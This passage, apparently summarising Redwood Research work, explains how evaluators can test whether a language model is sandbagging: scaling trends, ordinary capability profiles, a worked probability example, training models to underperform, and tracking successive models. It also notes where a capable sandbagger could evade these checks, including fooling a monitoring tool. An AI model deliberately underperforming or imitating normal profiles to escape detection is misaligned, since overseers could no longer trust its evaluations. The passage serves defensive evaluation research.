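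A second kind of evidence comes from scaling trends, which show how performance changes as developers build larger models. If performance on dangerous tasks rises smoothly from one model to the next, sandbagging is less likely, because a model would have to underperform by just the right amount to stay on the curve. Redwood expects this to be especially difficult for the first models that try. But many abilities do not follow a predictable trend, and for those, neither a sudden drop nor its absence is strong evidence about whether a model is sandbagging.

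The third is an ordinary capability profile. Language models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, and Redwood cites research by Weij and colleagues showing that departures from this pattern can make sandbagging very easy to detect. A model that underperforms on only a few tasks may therefore stand out, while if it underperforms on many, developers are more likely to remove the behaviour as they try to improve the model. This dilemma is weaker for unusual abilities. For example, Redwood does not know how well to expect a model to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool, so poor performance there might not look suspicious.

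A smooth trend and an ordinary profile should reassure the evaluator less the better a sandbagging model could imitate them. Suppose the prior probability of sandbagging is 5%, and 95% of models that are not sandbagging would pass both checks. If only 20% of sandbagging models would pass, passing lowers the probability of sandbagging to 1.1%. If 90% would pass, it falls only to 4.7%. If the evaluator cannot rule out a perfect imitator, which would pass as often as a model that is not sandbagging, the worst-case probability stays at 5%.

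Developers can try to measure this by training models to underperform and seeing whether their elicitation methods restore the original performance. Success with several kinds of underperformance would be fairly strong evidence that the methods work more widely. But a model trained to underperform may differ from one that learned to do so without developers intending it. The experiments also cannot cover abilities that nobody has yet elicited, because developers have no original performance to compare with.

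The evaluator may have a stronger argument if they have followed a series of models. If the first attempts at sandbagging are likely to be clumsy, and careful checks of each new model have found no irregularities, skilled sandbagging in the latest one becomes less plausible. This argument depends on the skill developing gradually enough for a clumsy version to appear in a model the evaluator tested.
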